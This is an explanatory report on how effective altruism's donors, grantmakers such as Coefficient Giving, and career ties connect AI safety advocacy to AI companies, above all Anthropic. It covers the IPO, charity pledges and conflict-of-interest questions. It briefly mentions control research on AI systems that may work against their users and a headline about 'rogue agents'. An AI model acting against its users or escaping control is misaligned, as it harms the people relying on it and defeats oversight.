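# Effective altruism's funding ties to technology companies and the credibility of AI safety advocacy

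## What is effective altruism, and why does it fund work on AI risk?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how people can do the most good with their money and careers. It developed in the late 2000s with a focus on charities for the global poor. From about 2015, its donors also became the main philanthropic backers of work on severe risks from artificial intelligence. Many of these donors made their money in technology companies, and increasingly in AI companies, so critics suspect that the warnings they fund serve the industry.

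### Origins and causes

In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that if people ought to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, they also ought to give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. An AFP explainer in The Standard (October 2026) traces the roots of effective altruism to that argument. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do with the money they receive. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities. Singer recalls speaking to the small Oxford group at the time in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* (2026). Its members had found that some charities achieve hundreds of times more than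 others, and they put their research online for anyone to use.

Earlier charity evaluators had mostly looked at overheads and executive pay. GiveWell looked at results and found large differences. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's own website, gives GiveWell's estimate that insecticide-treated bed nets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one. This focus on measured results also helps explain who joined. Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Madrid, told AFP that a movement built on data appeals more easily to people who use data to make decisions, which in practice meant engineers, entrepreneurs and some financiers.

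The name came later, on 3 December 2011, when seventeen people chose it while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019). MacAskill defines effective altruism as an intellectual project of using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and a practical project of acting on the findings. As a working assumption, he takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition contains no duty to give, and 80 percent of the EA leaders who answered a 2015 survey preferred to leave one out.

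The definition also doesn't name a cause. Someone can accept it and still think that fears about AI are overblown, and many people who fear AI have never heard of effective altruism. The movement has no leader or spokesperson, and some people with close ties to it, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, say they don't belong to it. Any count of "effective altruists" in AI therefore depends a good deal on how the person counting decides who qualifies.

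Most of the movement's effort goes to three causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. It was already working on all three in 2016, a year for which MacAskill credits it with providing bed nets for 6.5 million children, sparing 360 million hens from cages, and helping to make technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that global health has received much more money for many years (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

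### From bed nets to existential risk

Members who want to compare causes usually ask how large a problem is, how neglected it is and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. Some treat the three as factors in a product:

*good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness*

Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that would be solved if total effort rose by a given percentage. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar raises total effort, which is larger when fewer people are working on the problem.

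*Effective altruism in depth* applies the test to pandemics by comparing them with terrorism. Terrorism has killed around 500,000 people in fifty years, while COVID-19 alone killed over 21 million. Yet the United States has spent around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism over the last decade, and about $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics. Based on scale and neglect, an extra dollar looks better spent on preventing pandemics. These figures don't measure tractability, which is the hardest of the three to estimate.

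Work to reduce existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, does well on the same test even if the risks are improbable. With about eight billion people alive, a project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, meaning the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Saving 8,000 lives with bed nets, at $5,500 per life, costs $44 million. A donor who believed that a $44 million research programme would lower the risk by one in a million should therefore value it as highly as the nets, even without counting people not yet born.

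Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, so it adds future people to the sum. If extinction would also prevent the lives of, say, another 80 billion people over the coming centuries, the same one-in-a-million reduction is worth 88,000 lives instead of 8,000. Singer reports that some members of the movement concluded that preventing extinction should come first, because the loss of all future generations would far outweigh any short-term concern. Not all members agree, but the case for spending on extinction risk does not depend on longtermism, since the reduction is worth 8,000 lives even without counting future generations.

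The argument does depend on the one-in-a-million figure. Researchers can test bed nets by giving them to some villages and not others, but nobody can run a trial on extinction. MacAskill concedes this, and replies that scientific method, broadly understood, includes theoretical models and rigorous argument as well as experiments. Campos and Schiff are less comfortable in their scholarly history of the field, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They point out that an extinction happens once and leaves nobody to learn from it, so grantmakers have to rely on indirect signs of success, and which signs they pick depends on what they already believe about how AI will develop. Because a sceptic of AI risk has no trials to read and has to weigh someone's judgement instead, it is natural to ask who pays that person.

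### Why AI in particular

Effective altruism's argument for funding work on AI risk starts from the leading companies' aim to build systems as good as people, or better, at all tasks. If they succeed, technological progress could speed up greatly, and in the worst case people would lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. Preventing that loss of control requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems further human values even when they match or surpass human abilities. *Effective altruism in depth* estimates that a few thousand researchers work on this problem, while hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of people work to make AI more powerful.

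Critics can doubt that AI of this kind is near, that it would be hard to control, or that research done now would help. Some regard the catastrophic scenarios as speculation. The claim that the work is neglected also weakens as funding brings in more researchers, because each one makes the next a little less valuable.

Concern about AI risk predates effective altruism. Singer points out that Alan Turing was warning of it in the 1950s. Campos and Schiff begin their history in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute first aimed to speed up the development of AI with general human abilities, and turned to the dangers in 2005. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience. Researchers at both institutes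 thought that alignment was extremely hard and that AI progress would at some point accelerate sharply.

The people from effective altruism who gained influence in the field from 2015 were more hopeful. They thought the technical problems were less intractable and expected AI to improve gradually, which would leave time to learn from each generation of systems. Because companies build those systems, anyone who wanted to study the best models or influence how developers handled them had reason to work with the companies or inside them. Karnofsky, who by then led the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, built up a funding programme while colleagues took jobs in industry. The movement's closeness to AI companies therefore comes both from where its donors earned their money and from a deliberate strategy for reducing risk. Critics tend to stress the money and defenders tend to stress the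 strategy, though the same grant or job can fit both accounts.

### What AI safety advocacy covers

AI safety advocacy is public argument, research and lobbying for measures against severe harm from advanced AI. The term covers a wide range of work:

- technical research on alignment, on the robustness of AI systems and on what happens inside them, along with programmes that train new researchers;
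- evaluation, in which outside organisations test a company's models for dangerous abilities or review its safety practices;
- policy work on matters such as mandatory audits, transparency rules and export controls;
- books and journalism about the risks;
- campaigns, from open letters and street protests to electoral spending.

AI safety overlaps with AI ethics, a field that developed around concerns about bias, discrimination, accountability and the power of those who deploy AI. The two share some aims, such as independent auditing, but AI safety gives more weight to catastrophe and to technical remedies. People in AI safety also disagree about the AI companies. Campos and Schiff describe one camp that sees OpenAI and Anthropic as more careful than their rivals, and another that blames both companies for speeding up the race and wants to halt advanced AI development.

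Many advocates of AI safety are not effective altruists. Campos and Schiff identify three events in 2023 that brought the subject into the mainstream. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, another winner, resigned from Google and cited the risks of AI. Then hundreds of professors and the chief executives of the top AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These events show concern well outside the movement, but the people involved include the heads of the companies whose interests are in question.

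Concern about AI has since spread to the wider public. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #85* (2026), reports that in the midterm elections of November 2026, a political action committee backing candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres saw its candidates win all six races in which it spent money. It is hard to say how much of this is about catastrophe. The newsletter, which comes from an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, notes that opponents of data centres have mostly talked about noise, electricity bills and the environment.

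### Conflict of interest, regulatory capture and three separate questions

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, could distort a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. Suppose a couple buying a house hire the inspector the seller's estate agent recommends. The inspector depends on such recommendations for his income, and agents are unlikely to recommend inspectors whose reports stop sales. He has a conflict of interest as soon as he takes the job, even if his report turns out to be accurate.

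Regulatory capture means regulation shaped to benefit the regulated firms, for instance by keeping out competitors. A town's established barbers might persuade the council to require 1,500 hours of training from anyone who opens a new shop, while exempting existing shops. Customers may get slightly safer shaves, but the barbers would certainly face fewer rivals. Real cases are seldom this clear. A rule that burdens small firms more than large ones does not by itself prove capture, because many honest safety rules do the same.

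A conflict of interest and a law that entrenches a company can occur separately. A researcher with a conflict of interest might lobby for a law that hurts her funder's company, and a legislator with no ties to anyone might write a law that entrenches that company.

A house buyer can ask whether the inspector has a tie to the agent, whether the tie changed the inspection report, and whether the report is true. Disputes about AI safety funding involve the same three questions, and people often answer one and treat the others as settled.

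The inspector's past referrals show whether he has a tie, just as an AI safety organisation's grant announcements, tax filings and staff employment histories show whether it has one.

**Did it change what was said?** To answer this, the buyers would need to know what the inspector would have written without the agent's involvement, and nobody can observe that. They can instead look at his reports from before the arrangement began, or at what an inspector with no link to the agent says about the same house. Funding can also affect which views get support. A donor who pays only people who already worry about AI need not change anyone's mind, but still changes which views come with salaries, conferences and fellowships. Campos and Schiff think that large, sustained grants let Coefficient Giving express its strategic preferences across the field in many ways. They also repeat a criticism that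 AI safety is close to a monoculture, though they trace this partly to the online community around Yudkowsky, which predates most of the money.

Whether advanced AI could escape human control depends on facts about AI systems and the people who run them, and grant records don't contain those facts. Similarly, a home inspector under a real estate agent's influence may still be right that a roof is sound, but someone has to examine the roof to find out. A critic who concludes that a warning is false just because of a donor's shareholding has skipped that examination. A defender also reasons badly by treating the truth of a warning as proof that money had no influence on who gave it.

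The dispute entered US national politics in September 2026, when the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The following month, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) attacked the movement from the left in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, which the magazine *The New Republic* presented as an account of how Silicon Valley's elite had found a justification for oligarchy in effective altruism.

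## Where does the money come from, and how much of it depends on AI companies?

Most of the philanthropic money behind AI safety advocacy has come from fortunes made at Facebook, at Skype and in cryptocurrency. Two of the donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also invested in Anthropic in 2021, when the company was new. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, which made Moskovitz's stake worth billions of dollars. The company, its founders and its staff have promised or set aside shares worth roughly $250 billion for charity, though very little of that has reached charities yet.

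### The Facebook fortune and Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, launched Good Ventures in 2011 with Cari Tuna, now his wife, to give his money away. Tuna left her job as a newspaper reporter to run their philanthropy. Moskovitz puts money into Good Ventures or into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. The staff of Coefficient Giving study causes and applicants and recommend almost all of the grants. Forbes India's *Change agents*, a late-2025 profile of the couple, put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures at about $10 billion, with more in donor-advised funds. The couple say they want to give away the vast majority of this wealth as quickly as they can.

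Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are legally separate, but Tuna chairs Coefficient and pays for most of its grants through Good Ventures. Coefficient has been looking for other donors, and in 2025 it got commitments of more than $200 million from other billionaires, including Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe and Lucy Southworth, who is married to Google co-founder Larry Page. They helped start funds for reducing lead poisoning and for economic growth. Coefficient also told Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is Coefficient, that it had raised over $300 million from outside donors in recent years for global health and wellbeing (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). None of this money was for AI, so Coefficient's AI grants appear to depend more on the Facebook fortune than its grants as a whole do.

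Published totals for this giving differ a lot. Forbes India credited Moskovitz and Tuna with more than $4 billion in donations by late 2025, including over $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), based on a September 2026 Semafor interview with chief executive Alexander Berger, put the organisation's giving at $7 billion so far, most of it from the couple, with $2 billion expected in 2026 alone. By late November, the broadcaster KSL was reporting a total of more than $8 billion since 2014. The Forbes India figure covers only the couple's donations, while the other two cover everything Coefficient has directed. The counts may also differ in how they treat grants promised but not yet paid.

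AI has received a minority of the money. Global health has received the largest share of the couple's giving over the years, including $308 million for the Malaria Consortium. AI's share for 2026 can be at most about half, because $1 billion of the expected $2 billion is a single allocation to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The other billion or so has to cover farm animal welfare, scientific research and everything else that Coefficient funds, as well as AI safety. The exact share would also depend on how grants are classified, since Coefficient pays for a good deal of effective altruism's general infrastructure, and some of the people who pass through it go on to work on AI.

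A minority of Coefficient's budget can still be a lot of money for a small field. Coefficient's grant records list a November 2025 grant of $36,566,000 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. Berger told Smith that the infrastructure Redwood belongs to "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". In making that argument for the grants, Berger also acknowledged how much the field depends on them.

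The couple's direct dealings with AI companies began in 2017, when they donated $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit through their foundation. Neither they nor the foundation owns any of OpenAI. In 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million, and he later served as a non-voting board observer. In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. Tuna told Forbes that they wanted any large return to go back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

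### Skype, FTX and the Future of Life Institute

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led that same 2021 round at Anthropic. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which holds grant rounds for organisations working on threats to humanity's survival. His fortune predates Anthropic, as Moskovitz's does, but *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among the early investors who stood to gain from the listing. Unlike Moskovitz, he led the investment round and finances grants in the same field without a large organisation like Coefficient in between, a difference that matters to critics. Calculating his exposure would require the current size of his stake and the value of his other assets.

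Sam Bankman-Fried was briefly a bigger presence in the movement than Tallinn. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million in Anthropic, the largest investment in the company by any effective altruist. FTX's charitable arm also promised grants to many effective altruist organisations through its Future Fund. FTX collapsed in 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Some organisations never received the grants they had been counting on, and the bankruptcy estate demanded that others return theirs. The estate began selling the Anthropic shares in 2024. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, report proceeds of $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers, so none of the money funds AI safety work today.

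People arguing about Anthropic's money often cite FTX as a warning, but the two cases differ legally. Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that even if AI shares crashed, nobody could claw back gifts made from equity that employees had honestly earned. A crash would still shrink gifts that donors had promised but not yet made. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

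The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, has a different mix of donors. Moskovitz and Tuna gave it $1 million about a decade ago. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015, long before he started his own AI company, xAI. Its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum network, who donated cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. That is also technology money, but its value depends little on Anthropic's share price, so the institute is an exception to the claim that all AI safety organisations depend on one company.

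### What Anthropic raised in November 2026

Reports of how much Anthropic raised range from about $80 billion to more than $107 billion, mainly because they count different sales. KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) lists three. The company sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, for a total of $79 billion. The founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares, worth about $1.9 billion. Private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were to add $26 billion. The first two add up to just over $81 billion, and all three to just over $107 billion.

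Almost all of this money is for running and expanding the business. The founders can spend or give away their $1.9 billion. The larger charitable sums in the news are the value of shares that people or the company still hold, so they change with the share price every trading day.

Anthropic's seven founders have all pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. KSL valued the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, which roughly matches the share counts in the prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reproduces the founders' holdings as of 30 September. Each held between 241 million and 245 million shares, for a total of 1.70 billion. At $83 a share, the holdings were worth $141 billion, and 80 percent of that is $113 billion.

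The founders' pledge is not legally binding, and they haven't published a timetable or a list of recipients. Its dollar value also changes quickly. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer put the pledge at $37.8 billion. Eight months later it was worth about three times as much, although none of the founders had promised anything more.

Employees have also pledged shares to charity. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each pledged by newer staff. The Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported that about half of the staff take part. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relayed TechCrunch's estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that matching would add about $53 billion. Anthropic has reserved more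 than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September.

The rest of TechCrunch's $156 billion is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced on 18 October 2026 and endowed with 5 percent of its shares. The headline total leaves out the founders' pledge. TechCrunch also used a share price of about $95, from after trading began. At the listing price of $83 the four sums look like this:

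| Shares for charity | Who supplies them | Who chooses the recipients | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge, 80% of their equity | The seven founders | Each founder | $112 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund, nearly 850 million shares | Anthropic | Anthropic | $71 billion |
| Matching, over 550 million shares | Anthropic | The employee who made the pledge | $46 billion |
| Staff pledges, about 240 million shares | Employees | The employee | $20 billion |

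The total is about $250 billion, though this may count some money twice if founders have used the matching programme for part of their own pledge. That is about 3 billion of the company's 17 or 18 billion shares, or roughly 17 percent. Anthropic's own figure is roughly 20 percent.

### Company money, shareholders' money and staff money

Different people control different parts of what critics and journalists often call "Anthropic money". Anthropic's management decides on corporate gifts, such as $50 million for the city of San Francisco and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. Organisations that depend on such gifts have a reason not to annoy the company. Shareholders such as Moskovitz and Tallinn gain when Anthropic does well, but they can fund whomever they like, including people who want the company to slow down. Staff also choose whom to fund, but their salaries, colleagues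 and unsold shares tie them to the company. The founders are both shareholders and managers, so a grant from one of them is hard to separate from the company's interests, even when it comes from a private account.

The matching programme makes it even harder to separate company money from employee money, since the company supplies the shares and an employee picks the charity. A nonprofit could truthfully say that it takes no money from AI companies while relying on donations from their employees. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Coefficient's predecessor and now works at Anthropic, has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

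Anthropic has more control over the Public Benefit Fund than the fund's name suggests. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. By law, a private foundation must pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year, or around $3.5 billion on a holding of $71 billion, but this fund has no such duty. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, said in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that Anthropic need not give anything away and could take the money back if it chose.

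Anthropic says it chose the structure for flexibility, because it might make large donations to existing charities or pay money directly to groups of people, such as those who lose work to AI. The board can also add 2 percent of the company's shares each time the valuation rises by half, so the fund would grow faster if Anthropic did. The board could first do this at about $124.50 a share.

Anthropic has barred the equity in its new public benefit fund from going to political contributions or lobbying at any level, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. If the company keeps to this, the largest pool of charitable money it controls can't pay for campaigns on AI regulation. The reported bar covers only shares in the fund, so the company, its founders and its staff can still spend other money on politics.

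Whoever controls Anthropic therefore also controls the fund. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent interests beyond those of investors, elects a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders would largely run the company for as long as they stayed, and that they could overrule the trust with the employees' support.

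Nobody knows how much of the pledged equity will go to AI safety. TechCrunch interviewed employees and institutions and expects the money to favour effective altruist and AI safety organisations. But at least one founder plans to donate to a US government savings scheme for children, and global health and animal charities are also preparing for an influx. If the founders gave away a tenth of their $112 billion each year, and a tenth of those gifts went to AI safety, it would receive about $1.1 billion a year. That is more than Coefficient is likely to have in 2026 for all its causes outside GiveWell's charities.

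Donations from Anthropic employees will arrive gradually, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of what they give will also sit in donor-advised funds first. Staff who want to fund AI safety have already given some money, but the whole field's dependence on Anthropic equity is mostly a prediction about the next few years.

### How exposed is Good Ventures to Anthropic?

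On 14 September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) asserted that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, worth more than $7 billion, made up the majority of the Good Ventures portfolio. If he was right, most of the money behind the largest grantmaker in AI safety would depend on the value of one AI company.

Financial exposure is the value of the stake divided by the value of everything the funder owns, including the stake:

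*exposure = stake ÷ (stake + other assets)*

Neither number on the right is public. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which covered Bass's post without vouching for it, gives the best available figures for estimating them. Forbes estimated that the donated shares were at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, which made the stake worth at most $7.7 billion. At the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation, the maximum is $12 billion. Good Ventures' latest tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets.

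If all of the older $10.1 billion total is counted as other assets, the Anthropic stake would have been $7.7 billion out of $17.8 billion, or 43 percent. Dividing $7.7 billion by $10.1 billion gives 76 percent, which wrongly suggests a majority because it compares a stake valued at a 2026 share price with an older total. Forbes had valued the same stake at only $500 million in November 2025, so the $10.1 billion can't have included anything close to $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock. The increase in the stake's value therefore has to be added to the total too.

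The $500 million estimate also suggests that the stake may be much smaller than the ceiling. Anthropic was worth $60 billion in January 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. Its value in November 2025 was presumably between the two, so a $500 million holding would be between 0.13 and 0.83 percent of the company. The next table covers that range, with other assets fixed at $10.1 billion.

| Stake in Anthropic | Exposure at $965 billion | Exposure at $1.5 trillion |
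|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 43% ($7.7 billion) | 54% ($12.0 billion) |
| 0.6% | 36% ($5.8 billion) | 47% ($9.0 billion) |
| 0.4% | 28% ($3.9 billion) | 37% ($6.0 billion) |
| 0.2% | 16% ($1.9 billion) | 23% ($3.0 billion) |
| 0.13% | 11% ($1.3 billion) | 16% ($2.0 billion) |

When Bass made his claim, a majority would have required a stake of about 1.05 percent, which is above Forbes's ceiling. Other assets may have shrunk since the filing, but subtracting the full $2 billion that Coefficient expects to give in 2026 raises the highest estimate of the stake's share to only 49 percent. Since the listing, any stake above 0.67 percent would be a majority. On these figures, Bass was probably wrong in September but could be right today if the stake is near the top of its possible range.

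Dilution lowers these figures slightly, because each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company when new shares are issued. If the private buyers also paid $83 a share, the listing and the private sales created about 1.27 billion shares, or 7 percent of the company. A stake of 0.8 percent beforehand would have fallen to about 0.74 percent, worth $11.2 billion, and the exposure would have fallen from 54 percent to 52 or 53 percent.

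A bigger uncertainty is whether Good Ventures holds the shares. In its filing, the foundation names hundreds of public stocks but groups its private equity and venture capital holdings into general categories, and it does not name Anthropic. Moskovitz has said that the shares are "entirely in our foundation", which most naturally means Good Ventures. But when the New York Times asked in November which nonprofit held the stake, the couple's spokesman declined to say, according to the extract in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. If another nonprofit holds the shares, Good Ventures' own exposure to Anthropic may be close to zero, but the couple's charitable money as a whole would depend on the company just as much.

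It may make more sense to count everything the couple could give. Including Moskovitz's personal fortune, valued at $11 billion in late 2025, lowers the exposure to Anthropic at the listing price to between 8 and 36 percent. But some of the foundation's hundreds of public stocks probably also rise with spending on AI, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, builds its own AI models. Exposure to the AI industry is therefore likely to be higher than exposure to Anthropic, though nobody outside the foundation can say by how much.

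Moskovitz's main reply to critics is that the couple get no personal benefit from the shares. That answers the charge of private profit, provided the nonprofit keeps the proceeds for charity, but it does less to answer the charge about influence. Because the shares now belong to the fund that pays for grants, a rise in Anthropic's share price leads to more grants. Previously it added to Moskovitz's own wealth, though he planned to give most of it away anyway. On the day of the listing, he also told the New York Times that "A.I. is moving too fast" and that Anthropic should slow down along with everyone else at the frontier. An investor who only wanted a higher share price would be unlikely to say that then.

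According to Protos, Berger said the shares didn't literally go to Coefficient Giving. This is legally correct, but the couple's money reaches grantees mainly on Coefficient's recommendation, so the legal separation is weak evidence about the incentives. In the September interview, Smith raised the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger denied it and said Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Asked how large Coefficient might become, he said he had basically no idea, because Anthropic's donors were many individuals who would make up their own minds.

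Coefficient does hope to win some of those individuals over. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and OpenAI's foundation to be the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. In July 2026 Berger said that Coefficient "might grow a lot". Good Ventures' balance sheet shows only Coefficient's existing exposure. Because Coefficient is seeking donations from Anthropic's shareholders, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them even before they give it anything.

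Bass goes further and argues that the organisations Good Ventures supports, including the evaluator METR, would be crippled or die if Anthropic failed, but the accounts don't support this. If the Anthropic stake became worthless, Good Ventures would still have more money than Coefficient has given away since 2014, assuming the stake was not part of the $10.1 billion. That money would last about five years at the pace planned for 2026, with no investment returns and no new gifts from Moskovitz. At the top of the range, though, the stake more than doubles what the foundation has available to spend.

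TNW worries about the opposite case, in which a fall in AI shares cuts the budget for scrutinising AI just when scrutiny is most needed. That could happen if a serious accident caused the fall. If shares fell because AI was less capable than investors had hoped, AI safety would have less money, but the risks would probably be smaller too.

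## How do careers and personal ties connect the movement to AI companies?

Many people in AI safety work at an AI company, used to, or are close to someone who does. The closest ties are to Anthropic. Its president is married to a co-founder of the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and until January 2026 the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Such ties could affect what people say about the companies even if nobody tells them what to say. However, some researchers have given up shares, or risked losing them, to criticise their employers.

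### Jobs, pay and career advice

People who want to make AI safer can work for the companies that build it, for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, for nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, for think tanks or for universities. The companies can offer researchers stronger models and more computing power, and they pay very well. The effective altruism movement's jobs site, the *Opportunities Board*, lists a post at Anthropic managing research into how AI models work internally, with a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Company staff usually get shares too, which nonprofits can't offer. Government institutes can't match company pay either, which makes it harder for them to recruit.

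Effective altruists who plan to give away most of their money still have a reason to want the higher salary, because they can donate the difference. Leaving a company job can therefore be expensive even for someone who doesn't care about luxury.

Many people in the movement turn for career advice to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of a student talk at Oxford. Its co-founder Ben Todd explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* that the name refers to the length of a typical career, 40 years at 2,000 hours a year. The nonprofit's guide to jobs at leading AI companies, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), answers "it's complicated". It recommends considering jobs in alignment research, safety policy and information security, but advises against most other roles, from building more powerful models to sales, marketing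 and fundraising, unless readers have great trust in the company's leaders. It argues that most jobs at these companies speed up AI development, which leaves less time to make the technology safe.

Some applicants argue that if they turned down a harmful job, someone else would do it. 80,000 Hours thinks this is a weak excuse, because a company presumably hires the applicant it expects to do the best work, and that person would do the harmful work better too.

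80,000 Hours discloses a conflict of interest in a footnote. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, the guide warns people off most of the jobs that Anthropic needs to fill. But 80,000 Hours also runs a job board that has carried advertisements from AI companies. The post *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless, and argued that the movement should not give it free help with hiring. The writer also wanted Anthropic's advertisements removed, but thought the case for that was less clear.

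People also leave the companies for government and nonprofits. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* advises current staff of frontier companies and holds up two former OpenAI employees as examples. Jade Leung, who led governance work there, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop.

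Anthropic also looks for staff at the movement's events. Transformer found that nearly 30 of its employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky has personal ties to two of the leading AI companies. He joined OpenAI's board in 2017, the year Moskovitz and Tuna donated to it, and served until 2021. He was once Dario Amodei's roommate, and he married Dario's sister Daniela in 2017. Both Amodeis worked at OpenAI until late 2020, when they left to found Anthropic, so Karnofsky helped oversee his wife's employer for part of his time on the board.

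In January 2025 he joined Anthropic. Mathews and Goldman reported that the company made no announcement and that the news came out after he updated his LinkedIn profile. His job was to work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the dangers of its most powerful models, and he led the rewrite published in February 2026. Because he previously built up Coefficient's AI programme, people he once funded may have to judge the safety rules he is now helping to write.

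His career also fits his strategy as a grantmaker, which was to work with AI companies. Someone who sincerely believed in that strategy might well have taken the same job without a family connection. The marriage gives him a conflict of interest, but an outsider can't tell from that alone how much it influences his view of Anthropic.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Coefficient's predecessor, Open Philanthropy, also moved to Anthropic in November 2025, to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He published a long explanation of his doubts about the decision, in which he was unusually frank about how a job at an AI company might affect his judgement.

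### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors, to stop the company from putting shareholders' profits ahead of the public good. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and trustees now choose their successors in consultation with the company.

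| Trustee | Post when appointed | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the think tank RAND | From 2023, left by 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | From 2023, left by 2025 |
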